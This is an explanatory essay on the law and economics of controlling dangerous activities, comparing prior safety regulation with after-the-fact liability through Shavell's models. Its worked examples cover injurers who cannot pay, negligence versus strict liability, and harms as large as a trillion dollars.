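# Safety regulation before harm versus liability after it, when the harm would be catastrophic

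## Two ways to control a dangerous activity

Societies have two main legal tools for controlling activities that might injure other people. Prior (ex ante) regulation sets rules that people and firms must meet before or during an activity, whether or not any harm has occurred. Liability, the ex post tool, is a legal duty to pay for harm once it has happened and a victim's claim has succeeded. Many risky activities fall under both. For example, a driver has to keep to the speed limit and may also have to pay for a cyclist's broken leg. In the 1970s, economists began to work out how to divide the job between the two. The standard treatment is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

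Suppose a homeowner wants to fell a large tree beside a neighbour's garage. Rules set in advance may cover only minor parts of the job. The state guide *Massachusetts law about neighbors and trees* lists a statute that restricts the cutting of shade trees on public ways and a regulation that forbids unnecessary noise from power saws between nine at night and seven in the morning. Neither covers which way the trunk should fall. If it falls on the garage, the neighbour can sue, and the prospect of paying for the damage gives the homeowner a reason to use ropes or hire a professional.

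A chemical plant on the edge of a town, by contrast, is regulated before it causes any harm. Officials can require filters, stronger tanks and training for the staff who handle hazardous waste, and they can inspect the plant and fine its owner even if nothing has leaked. Residents can still sue if something does leak.

Either activity could be controlled by the other method. A town could send an inspector to every tree felling, and a state could let chemical plants run as their owners liked and leave it to the courts to award damages for any harm. Both ideas sound wrong to most people, and the economic theory is largely an attempt to explain why.

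Both tools exist because of external harm, meaning a loss that falls on people outside an activity rather than on whoever carries it on. Faure (1998) gives the example of a factory whose smoke does 200 of damage to each of three neighbours, when a filter costing 500 would stop it. The filter is worth buying because it would prevent 600 of damage, but a factory that pays nothing for its smoke has no financial reason to buy one. The neighbours would pay for the filter themselves if bargaining took no time or money, a point that the economist Ronald Coase made famous in 1960. But bargaining usually takes a great deal of both. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that victims are often too numerous to organise, unaware that they are at risk, or unable to tell in advance who will injure them.

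### Why full payment produces the right amount of care

In this literature, care means spending or effort that lowers the probability or size of harm. More care is not always better, because it uses up resources. In the basic theory, the social goal is to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cause harm of 100 and an injurer who can choose among three levels of care.

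| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. With moderate care, an accident still happens one time in ten, which may be uncomfortable, but preventing more accidents would cost more than it saved.

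With no liability, the injurer spends nothing on care and society bears the full 15. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its own costs then equal the "total cost to society" column, so it picks moderate care, which is now the cheapest choice for the injurer as well as for society.

The same point holds in general. Write *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* for the harm. Society wants the smallest possible value of

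*x + p(x)h*.

An injurer who always pays in full spends *x* on care and an average of *p(x)h* on damages. Its total cost is therefore *x + p(x)h*, the same as society's, so the level of care that minimises its cost also minimises society's. If care can vary smoothly, that level (written *x\**) is the point where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

This is attractive as policy because the court needs to know so little. It measures the damage and orders payment. The homeowner, who can see how the tree leans and what a professional would charge, weighs the risk against the cost of care. But the result depends heavily on the injurer paying for the full harm. If the injurer in the table paid only 50 for each accident instead of 100, its average total cost would be 7.5 with no care, 8 with moderate care and 10 with high care, so it would take no care.

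Under negligence, the more common rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the court sets the required level at moderate care, the last column of the table shows the injurer's costs: 15 with no care, 3 with moderate care, when it pays only for the ropes, and 6 with high care. The injurer therefore chooses moderate care again. J. P. Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the efficient level of care.

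Negligence requires more of the court, though, which has to establish both what the injurer did and what it should have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for the second task, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss. But courts cannot assess some kinds of care. A court can find out how fast a driver was going, for example, but is unlikely to find out how often the driver checked the mirror. Strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check it.

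### How much, as well as how carefully

The harm from a risky activity depends on how much of it people do and how carefully they do it. The amount is called the activity level, such as miles driven, trees felled or tonnes of chemical produced. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced the distinction between activity level and care, which is where the two liability rules differ.

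In Shavell's numerical example, each time the injurer from the earlier table engages in the activity, it takes moderate care at a cost of 3 and creates expected harm of 10. Each repetition adds to the injurer's total benefit, but by less than the one before.

| Times | Total benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net benefit to society | Injurer's net benefit under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
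| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 54 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 19 | 59 |

Society is best off if the injurer stops after two rounds. A third round adds a benefit of 9 but costs 3 in care and 10 in expected harm. Under strict liability, the injurer bears the full 13 and stops. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it compares 9 with 3 and goes on to a third round. Drivers under a negligence rule will likewise be perfectly careful but still go out "on a mere whim", as Shavell puts it.

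Liability affects how much of an activity firms carry out through the prices they charge. If taxi companies pay for every pedestrian they hit, fares rise to cover the expected cost and people take fewer taxis. If the companies pay only when a driver was careless, fares leave out the cost of other accidents, so they stay too low and people take too many rides.

Courts could in principle fix this by finding people negligent for doing too much of something. They rarely try, because they would have to find out how many trips or tonnes there had been and judge how much good each additional one did. The same problem arises with anything else that is hard to include in a standard of care. Shavell (2008), in a later survey also titled *Liability for Accidents*, gives research and development as an example. Prior regulation usually doesn't limit how much people do either. A rule may require a factory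 to fit a smoke scrubber without limiting its output.

The weakness is more serious when more expected harm remains after proper care. Blasting with explosives leaves far more than mowing a lawn, where the remaining harm is trivial. This gives an economic reason for the pattern in Anglo-American law, where negligence is the normal rule and strict liability covers a short list of activities such as blasting, storing flammable liquids and transporting nuclear materials. The law follows this reasoning only roughly. Germany and France apply strict liability when a car hits a pedestrian, but the United States does not. American courts also require a dangerous activity to be uncommon before they impose strict liability. Shavell (2018) regards this requirement as a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that has become widespread.

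Victims can often reduce risk as well, but they have less reason to if they know that someone else will always compensate them. The usual remedy is to deny or reduce compensation to careless victims. This restores their incentive to take care but does not correct their activity level, and Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care can get everyone's care and activity level right at once. The problem matters less for the harms of most interest here, since people who live near a chemical plant, for example, can do little to make it safer.

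### Deterrence and compensation

Lawsuits deter harm by giving people a reason to avoid causing it. They also compensate victims, which many people see as their purpose, but ordinary accident insurance does this much more cheaply. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. He concludes that if there were no need to influence behaviour, it would be best to abolish liability and rely on insurance.

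Insuring victims and deterring injurers can also require different sums of money. The death of a child is a terrible loss, but it may not increase the parents' need for money, and courts that base damages on lost future earnings tend to award little for it. A small award may be reasonable as insurance, but it is far too low as a deterrent because the injurer pays much less than the value of the harm. Shavell suggests that the injurer also pay a fine to the state.

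Many people believe that a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged, whatever the effect on future accidents. Shavell acknowledges this idea but leaves it out of the economic analysis for convenience. Anyone who gives it weight will see more value in lawsuits than someone who relies on the economic analysis alone.

### Four considerations, and one that is missing

If injurers always paid in full for the harm they caused, strict liability would be enough and the chemical plant would need no inspectors. Shavell identifies four considerations that determine how far real cases depart from this and whether regulation or liability is better.

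- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves decisions about care to the firm, which is an advantage when the firm understands the risk better than the regulator does and a drawback when it does not.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could not pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Chance of a suit.** The same is true of a firm that expects to escape being sued, perhaps because nobody will be able to trace the harm to its source.
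- **Running costs.** Courts generally start work only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check firms that will never hurt anyone.

Regulation can cost far more to enforce than liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000 and so cut the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. A regulator who checks every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. Under negligence, a restaurant without sprinklers faces expected damages of $4,000, so it installs them. A court then has to check only the 1% of restaurants that still have a fire, which costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would narrow the gap but not close it. The example assumes that every restaurant could pay $100,000 in damages and that courts make no mistakes, and Shavell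 accepts that inability to pay and difficulty proving causation can make regulation the better choice.

Liability suits the tree case on all four counts. The homeowner knows more about the tree than any official, can probably pay for a damaged garage, and cannot easily hide, and the courts get involved only if something goes wrong. For pollution, Faure finds that most of the considerations favour prior rules. Polluters may be insolvent, and damage spread over many people may not lead to a lawsuit. He adds that regulators can obtain information more easily. This is his most debatable point, since a plant's own engineers see more of it than a visiting inspector does. Faure also cites the economist Donald Dewees, who found that environmental quality in North America improved substantially through regulation and not so much through lawsuits. That agrees with the theory, although economic growth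 and the weather also affected pollution over the same period.

Shavell's list omits irreversibility. He discusses losses that money cannot replace, such as a family photograph album or a life, but he handles them by adding to *h* and warns that courts will find the added amount hard to measure. Other writers treat irreversibility as a separate reason for prior rules. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that private lawsuits deal badly with risks of irreparable injury and that direct regulation compensates for this. American federal rules on environmental and workplace hazards sometimes require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify, and the paper defends them on moral grounds that depart from the economic approach.

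Catastrophic harm creates problems for the theory in both respects. The term covers harm far larger than the assets of whoever causes it, up to harm that no payment could repair, so whether harm is catastrophic depends partly on who causes it. A fire that does $50 million of damage is catastrophic if a small contractor started it, but a manageable claim if a large oil company did. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, observed that even large firms' potential for harm is frequently great compared with what they own. Someone felling a tree will almost never cause more harm than they can pay for, but the owner of a chemical plant beside a town may well do so. The proof that strict liability produces the right amount of care does not apply to an owner who could pay only part of the bill.

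## Shavell's model of the choice

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, expressed three of the four considerations mathematically: knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a suit. He left out running costs.

Many firms carry on the same kind of activity. Each can spend *x* on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, *p(x)*, though by less with each extra dollar. The firms differ only in *h*, the harm an accident would do, and each knows its own *h*. The regulator knows how *h* is distributed across the firms, from *a* to *b*, but doesn't know the *h* of any particular firm. It might know, for example, that each fuel tank in a county could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage, without knowing which tanks stand next to houses.

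Firms and society are both risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average costs. As before, society wants each firm to minimise *x + p(x)h*. The level of care that does this, *x\*(h)*, rises with *h*. For example, a tank beside a house needs more care than one in an empty field. Neither regulation nor liability produces exactly this pattern of care.

### One tool at a time

Suppose that firms face only liability. Each has assets *y*, and once it has done harm, victims sue it successfully with probability *q*. A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so a successful suit costs it either *h* or *y*, whichever is smaller. It therefore chooses *x* to minimise

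*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

This is society's problem with *q · min(h, y)* in place of *h*. The firm takes the care that would be right if the harm were only as large as the payment it expects to make. That is Shavell's Proposition 1, and in symbols the firm's care is

*x_L(h) = x\*(q · min(h, y))*.

Care is efficient only if *q* = 1 and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm's incentive is diluted and it takes too little care. A firm that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and expects victims to win half the time will take the care appropriate to a $30,000 accident. Care rises with potential harm until the harm equals the firm's assets, then stays flat, so this firm would take no more care if it could do $60 million of harm.

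Now suppose that firms face only regulation. Since the regulator cannot tell the firms apart, it sets one standard of care, *s*, that every firm must meet in order to operate. It minimises *s + p(s)E(h)*, where *E(h)* is the average harm across firms. By Proposition 2, the best standard is

*s\* = x\*(E(h))*,

the level of care that would be right for a firm posing the average risk. Firms that could do less harm than average spend too much, and firms that could do more spend too little. But their assets and their chances of escaping a suit make no difference, because they have to comply before anything goes wrong.

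So liability makes care vary with risk but leaves it too low, while regulation gets the average right but ignores the variation. By Proposition 3, regulation is better if *q* or *y* is low enough, or if the firms are similar enough. Otherwise liability is better.

The first part can be proved by starting with the case where *q* or *y* is zero. Firms under liability then take no care. The regulator could have produced the same result with a standard of zero, but it chose a higher one because that reduced the cost to society, so regulation must be better in this case. As *q* rises, the cost to society falls under liability and stays the same under regulation, so once liability becomes the better choice, it remains so. The same argument works for *y*. When firms are nearly identical, a uniform standard suits them almost perfectly, so even mild dilution of their incentives under liability can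 make regulation the better choice.

### Shavell's numbers

In Shavell's example, the chance of an accident is *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)*, where *x* is the number of dollars spent on care, so each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance by about a tenth. Harm is distributed evenly across the multiples of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000.

Efficient care is the point where one more dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar, or *0.1 · e^(−0.1x) · h* = 1. Solving for *x* gives

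*x\*(h) = 10 ln(0.1h)*,

which runs from about $69 for the least dangerous firm to $92 for the most dangerous. At that level of care the chance of an accident is 10/*h*, so the expected harm is always $10, whatever the size of *h*. The average firm could do $55,000 of harm, so the best standard under regulation alone is 10 ln(5,500), or $86.12.

Shavell tries three combinations of assets and probability of suit. The joint standard in the table is the best standard for firms that are also liable. The average costs include both care and expected harm, and follow from his formulas.

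| Assets and chance of suit | Most care any firm takes under liability alone | Average cost, liability alone | Best joint standard | Firms that the joint standard affects | Average cost, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $88.82 | $94.73 | $70 | Harm below about $13,000 | $94.73 |
| $70,000, 65% | $84.23 | $96.17 | $76 | Harm below about $31,000 | $96.04 |
| $60,000, 50% | $80.06 | $99.44 | $86.12 | All | $96.13 |

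For comparison, regulation alone costs an average of $96.13 in every row, and perfectly efficient care would cost $94.62.

When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone comes within 11 cents of the ideal outcome and clearly does better than regulation. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, regulation clearly does better. Shavell reports that liability also does better with $70,000 and 65%, but regulation is ahead by four cents under his own formulas, so this case is best treated as a tie. It also shows roughly where the advantage shifts between liability and regulation in this example. Firms in this case expect to pay at most $45,500 for harm of up to $100,000.

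### Using both tools

If a firm must meet the standard and also pay for harm, it takes whichever level of care is higher: the standard *s* or the level *x_L(h)* that it would choose from fear of damages. Proposition 4 describes the best standard under joint use, which Shavell writes as *s\*\**. If firms' incentives are diluted, but not too severely, then

*x\*(a) < s\*\* < s\**.

The regulatory standard should be lower than it would be without liability, but higher than the level of care appropriate to the least dangerous firm. Some firms will then take more care than the standard requires.

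Under regulation alone, lowering the standard saves money at firms that pose little danger but also leads the most dangerous firms to spend less on care, so the regulator has to weigh the two effects. When firms are also liable, the more dangerous ones keep up their care to avoid damages, and only the less dangerous ones, which were spending too much, cut back. The regulator can therefore ignore firms that would exceed the standard anyway and set it to suit the average harm among the rest. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the standard affects only those that could do between $10,000 and about $13,000 of harm, and the right level of care for them is about $70.

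The standard should still exceed *x\*(a)*. If the regulator raises it slightly above that level, the least dangerous firm loses almost nothing, because its care remains close to the best level for that firm. Slightly more dangerous firms that were taking too little care all move closer to their best levels.

The best joint standard is certain to be lower than *s\** if the most dangerous firms would exceed *s\** from fear of damages alone (*x_L(b) > s\**). This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the $70,000 and 65% case, no firm would reach *s\** ($86.12) from fear of damages alone, yet the best joint standard is still lower, at $76. If incentives are diluted severely enough, liability cannot make up for any reduction in the standard, so *s\*\* = s\**. If there is no dilution (*q* = 1 and *y* ≥ *b*), the standard should be zero because liability already produces efficient care.

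Proposition 5 ranks the methods accordingly:

- If *q* or *y* is low enough that *s\*\* = s\**, regulation alone is best and liability adds nothing.
- If incentives are diluted less than that, joint use is best.
- If *q* = 1 and *y* ≥ *b*, liability alone is best.

Shavell most stresses using regulation and liability together, but the gains in his example are tiny. When firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, adding a $70 standard to liability saves a tenth of a cent per firm. When they have assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance, adding a $76 standard saves 13 cents. The model omits running costs, which could easily exceed either saving. Joint use here mainly protects against picking the wrong tool, since its result is never worse than that of the better tool alone.

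Later writers also recommended combining regulation with liability, but for different reasons. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that earlier models favouring joint use depended on persistent errors in enforcement. He showed that joint use can be better even without such errors if some injurers are richer than others. Shavell assumes that all firms have the same assets. When their assets differ, a safety standard can control the firms that could not pay damages, while the threat of liability controls those that could.

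*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) considers harms such as death, for which courts compensate victims only in part. It finds that a safety rule can let courts require more care under negligence, and that the rule should then require less care than the courts do. This matches the legal doctrines that breaking a safety rule can itself count as negligence and that obeying one does not prove a firm was careful enough.

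Shavell suggests that society's actual choices follow the model, though only roughly, because interest groups and much else also influence the law. Regulation and liability are commonly used together, compliance with regulation generally gives no immunity from suits, and people tend to see regulatory requirements as minimums. This is suggestive evidence at best, because legislatures that added new rules on top of older court-made law, without following any theory, would have produced much the same arrangement.

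### When the regulator knows something the firms do not

In the basic model, firms know everything about their own risks. Shavell then considers a case in which the firm and the regulator each know something the other does not. Harm is the sum of two parts, *h = h₁ + h₂*. Only the firm knows *h₁*, which depends on its own circumstances, such as how many people live near its plant. Only the regulator knows *h₂*, which is the same for every firm. It might reflect the toxicity of a chemical that the whole industry uses, which only a large medical study could reveal.

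Firms have to base their decisions on the range of values that *h₂* might take. Under liability, a firm's care is

*x\*(q · E[min(h₁ + h₂, y)])*,

where the average is over the possible values of *h₂*. If the chemical is more toxic than firms expect, this mistake adds to the effect of diluted incentives, and care falls even further below the efficient level. If it is less toxic than they expect, the two errors partly cancel out. The regulator can use what it knows and set its standard at *x\*(E(h₁) + h₂)*. Regulation therefore gains a further advantage over liability when the true danger is much greater than firms believe.

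In the numerical version, *h₁* is uniformly distributed between $0 and $90,000, and *h₂* is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of being sued.

| Part of the harm that only the regulator knows | Best standard, regulation alone | Best standard with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

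Liability alone still beats regulation alone here, because incentives are only mildly diluted and firms differ widely. But the regulator's knowledge becomes far more useful when firms are also liable. A standard used by itself barely changes with what the regulator learns about *h₂*, since it mainly serves to make firms take care at all. The joint standard is zero if *h₂* is zero, because firms are already guarding against a danger that does not exist and a rule would only add cost. It rises to $81 if *h₂* is $20,000, to correct for firms' underestimate of the danger.

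If the regulator told firms what it knows, everyone would be back in the basic model. Shavell argues that information about risk can be too complex or technical to pass on easily. This is plausible for a dry cleaner using a solvent, but less plausible for a large chemical company with its own toxicologists.

### Why damages differ from a tax

Economists had already compared rules with financial incentives, most famously Martin Weitzman in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He considered a planner who wants more of something, such as clean air, but does not know exactly what it costs to produce. The planner can order a fixed quantity, or set a price and let the producer decide how much to supply. With a pollution tax, for example, the price is the tax a firm avoids by polluting less.

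Each method goes wrong in its own way. A fixed quantity ignores what the producer knows about its costs. A price makes use of that knowledge, but the quantity may end up far from what the planner wanted. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices is

*Δ = (σ² / 2C″²) · (C″ + B″)*.

Here *σ²* measures the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, *C″* is how steeply marginal cost rises, and *B″*, a negative number, is how steeply marginal benefit falls. Prices are better if *Δ* is positive, and quantities are better if marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises. One of his examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price might bring out too few, with disastrous results, so it is better to order the number required.

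Weitzman's result seems to support prior rules for catastrophic harm, where a small shortfall in safety could be ruinous. But it depends on a tax with a single fixed rate, as Kaplow and Shavell (2002) point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. If harm rises steeply with pollution, the tax can rise steeply too. A firm that faces a tax equal to expected harm at every level of pollution will minimise its own costs plus expected harm, which is what a planner who knew the firm's costs but was unsure of the harm would tell it to do.

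A quantity limit is an extreme tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it, and there is little reason to think that the true harm follows that pattern. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that uncertainty about harm is no argument for quantity limits, and they reject the common belief that such limits protect better against a very large harm. Weitzman had already acknowledged that more elaborate schedules were possible, but he considered only simple instructions because he thought complicated ones were costly to draw up and hard to understand.

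The argument applies most clearly to a single polluter. If many firms pollute the same air, the right tax for each depends on what the others emit, so nobody knows the exact rate until the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell think taxes keep their general advantage even then, though they base this partly on informal judgement.

To set a tax before harm occurs, the state has to estimate how large the harm will be, whereas a court can measure it afterward. In Shavell's model, liability therefore involves no mistakes about the size of the harm, and its only defect is that firms expect to pay too little. This accuracy is an advantage over a tax when the injurer can pay. It matters much less in a catastrophe, because measuring the harm accurately does not influence a firm that could pay only a small part of it.

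### The example at a trillion dollars

Shavell's example involves harms that a small business could cause. Suppose instead that a large firm could cause $1 trillion of harm, has $50 billion in assets and faces a 50% chance of a successful suit. The formula for the chance of an accident is the same, but amounts are now in millions of dollars, so *h* = 1,000,000, *y* = 50,000 and *q · min(h, y)* = 25,000. Nobody has measured how spending on safety affects the chance of such a disaster, so only the comparisons matter here.

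| | Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient care | 115.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 125 |
| Standard based on a tenfold underestimate of harm | 92.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 192 |
| Liability alone | 78.2 | 1 in 2,500 | 400 | 478 |

Under liability, the firm spends about a third less on care than it should, and the accident becomes 40 times as likely. The number 40 comes directly from the formula. With efficient care, the chance of an accident is 10/*h*. Under liability, it is 10/(*q · min(h, y)*), because the firm acts as if that were the harm. Dividing one by the other gives

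*h / (q · min(h, y))*,

which here is 1,000,000 / 25,000 = 40. The ratio grows in proportion to the harm once the firm's assets are exhausted. If the harm were $10 trillion, the firm would behave in the same way and the ratio would be 400.

The regulator doesn't need to be very accurate to improve on liability. If it believes the harm would be only $100 billion, a tenfold underestimate, it sets a standard of 92.1 and the total cost is 192, compared with 478 under liability. The total cost falls steadily as care rises from 78.2 to 115.1, so any standard in that range does better than liability. The standard would do worse only if the regulator put the harm below $25 billion, an underestimate of more than fortyfold.

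Switching from strict liability, which Shavell assumes, to negligence would not solve the problem. He notes that negligence changes the result only if assets and the chance of suit are high enough. A firm may then take full efficient care, because doing so frees it from liability. With this formula, that happens when the harm is less than about 2.7 times what the firm expects to pay. Every firm in the $80,000 and $70,000 cases meets this test, so negligence would work very well for them if courts could reliably identify efficient care. The trillion-dollar firm falls far short. It would have to spend 115.1 on care to escape liability, but spending 78.2 on care and risking a suit would cost it only 88.2 on average. Shavell returned to injurers who cannot pay in a 1986 paper.

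The model may make liability look better than it is by assuming that care affects only the chance of an accident. Real firms can often limit the damage as well, for example by storing less of a dangerous substance. *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) shows that the effects of limited assets depend on which of the two a firm can reduce. A firm with $50 billion would save nothing in damages by reducing a possible $1 trillion disaster to a $100 billion one, since either would bankrupt it.

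The illustration also makes regulation look better by making extra care very cheap. Another $23 million always cuts the chance of an accident tenfold, so a regulator that overestimates the harm tenfold raises the total cost only from $125 million to $139 million. If halving the chance of an accident always meant doubling the spending on care, liability would make the accident about 6 times as likely as it should be, instead of 40. Liability would still do worse than a standard based on a tenfold underestimate. But a tenfold overestimate would be just as costly as a tenfold underestimate, with either raising the total cost by about 74%, so a regulator could no longer assume that it was safer to err on the side of caution.

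The illustration also has only one firm, which removes the main advantage of liability. Suppose the regulator cannot distinguish the dangerous firm from others that could do no harm, and has to apply the same standard to all of them. Under liability, the harmless firms would spend nothing on precautions, so the total cost is 478 however many of them there are. Under the best uniform standard, they have to spend heavily on precautions they don't need, and the total cost is 445 with three harmless firms, 545 with four, and about 7,900 with 99. A strict prior rule for catastrophic harm therefore makes sense only if the regulator can tell, at least roughly, which firms could cause it.

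Finally, the model leaves out the value of the activity. It assumes that every firm keeps operating no matter what the rules cost, so it would not count the loss if a standard drove a useful firm out of business. It also misses a failure of liability, under which the firm in the illustration would go ahead with any project worth more than 88.2 to it, even though the project costs society 478.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer include the activity's value in their own model, which leads them away from joint use. When an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, the fear of lawsuits can discourage firms from worthwhile activities. They find that it may then be best for compliance with a safety standard to reduce or remove a firm's liability. On the figures above, removing the trillion-dollar firm's liability would not reduce its care as long as the standard was above 78.2,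 because the threat of damages would never have made the firm take more care than that.

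## When the injurer cannot pay

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the full damages it could owe, like the firm with $50 billion in the trillion-dollar example. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this limit on what injurers can lose changes the care they take, the activities they engage in and the insurance they buy.

His first example is an injurer who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer can lose only $30,000 even if the judgment is for $100,000, so strict liability leads the injurer to take only the care that would suit a $30,000 accident, as in the 1984 model.

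The ceiling also makes dangerous activities look cheaper to the injurer than they are. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million. A risk-neutral injurer under strict liability goes ahead if the benefit exceeds *x + p(x)y*, where *y* is its assets, but it should do so only if the benefit exceeds *x + p(x)h*, where *h* is the harm. The trillion-dollar firm would therefore accept some projects that cost society far more than they are worth.

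An insurer could pay what the injurer cannot, but the injurer has little reason to buy a policy. If the $100,000 accident has a 1% chance of happening, full cover costs $1,000 at a fair price. Without insurance, the injurer can lose only its $30,000 in assets, so its expected loss is $300. The other $700 of the premium would benefit only the victims. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral injurer in this position never buys insurance, and that a risk-averse one (which would pay to avoid uncertainty) buys it only if its assets are above a critical level.

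When injurers do buy liability insurance, its effect on their care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check for safety devices will charge less to firms that have them, and the firms will then take efficient care. But an insurer may be unable to tell how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators. The utility then has less reason to train them because the insurer bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. For the same reason, compulsory insurance can reduce care. In Shavell's model, injurers who must buy full cover from insurers who cannot observe care take no care at all.

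### Why negligence holds up better

Under negligence, an injurer who takes enough care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell shows that this difference leads some judgment-proof injurers to take efficient care. Those with very few assets ignore the negligence standard and act as they would under strict liability, but those with assets above a certain threshold, which is lower than the harm, meet the standard in full.

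The trillion-dollar example, with *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)* and certain suit, shows where the switch comes. All amounts are in millions of dollars. Under strict liability, a firm with assets *y* spends 10 ln(0.1*y*) on care and pays an average of 10 in damages. Under negligence, it can instead spend 10 ln(0.1*h*), which is 115.1, and owe nothing. It prefers to do so if

*10 ln(0.1h) ≤ 10 ln(0.1y) + 10*,

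which simplifies to *y ≥ h/e*. The firm takes full care once its assets exceed about 37% of the harm, or $368 billion.

| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Firm's total cost | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 85.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $200 billion | 99.0 | 1 in 20,000 | 109.0 | 99.0 | 1 in 20,000 |
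| $400 billion | 106.0 | 1 in 40,000 | 116.0 | 115.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $700 billion | 111.6 | 1 in 70,000 | 121.6 | 115.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 trillion | 115.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 125.1 | 115.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Meeting the legal standard would cost the firm 115.1 on average. With $200 billion in assets, it would bear an average cost of only 109.0 by ignoring the standard, so it does. With $400 billion, ignoring the standard would cost it 116.0, so it takes full care. Under strict liability, no firm takes full care unless it owns the full $1 trillion.

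The 37% threshold depends on the formula linking spending on care to the chance of an accident. If halving that chance always required doubling the spending, the threshold would be 25%. The threshold also depends on how often victims sue and win. If they did so only half the time, it would double to 74% in the table's example, and if they did so less than 37% of the time, no firm would find full care worthwhile, however rich.

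A more serious limitation is that Shavell assumes courts know the efficient level of care. Suppose a court overestimates the harm tenfold and demands spending of 138.2. Even a firm that could pay the full trillion would ignore this standard, because doing so would cost it only 125.1 on average, so negligence would work no better than strict liability. If the court instead underestimates the harm tenfold, it sets a standard of 92.1, which every firm with more than about $37 billion would meet, including the firm with $50 billion, which would halve its chance of causing the disaster. But the richest firms would also stop at 92.1, when a correct standard would have led them to take full care. The best standard is therefore lower for a poor firm than for a rich one, and a court would have to know what each could pay.

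A negligence rule offers its advantage only if the court knows as much about proper care as a regulator would need to know in advance, though the court can see what went wrong.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest compare legal responses to injurers who cannot pay and also favour negligence. They find that negligence works best with damages set at the average harm when the injurer can affect only the chance of an accident. When the injurer can affect the size of the harm, damages should equal the actual harm.

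Neither negligence liability nor safety regulation corrects the activity level. A utility that takes the required care or follows the rules may still build a nuclear plant that is not worth having.

### Too much care, or the wrong kind

For convenience, Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But if care costs money, a firm that spends on safety leaves less for its victims to collect after an accident, and this can lead it to spend too much on safety, a possibility that Shavell's assumption hides.

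Suppose a firm owns 95 and could cause harm of 100. A safety device that costs 10 would cut the chance of an accident from 50% to 41%. The device is not worth its cost to society, because it prevents expected harm of only 9. Without it, the firm has a 50% chance of losing all 95, an expected loss of 47.5. With it, the firm expects to lose 44.85, made up of 10 for the device and 41% of the remaining 85. So the firm buys the device. The victims in effect bear part of the price, because the 10 spent on it is no longer available to compensate them after an accident.

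Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, identify this subsidy as one of two reasons for excessive care. It matters little for catastrophes, because the subsidy on each dollar spent on care is that dollar multiplied by the chance of an accident. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the subsidy is a thousandth of a cent.

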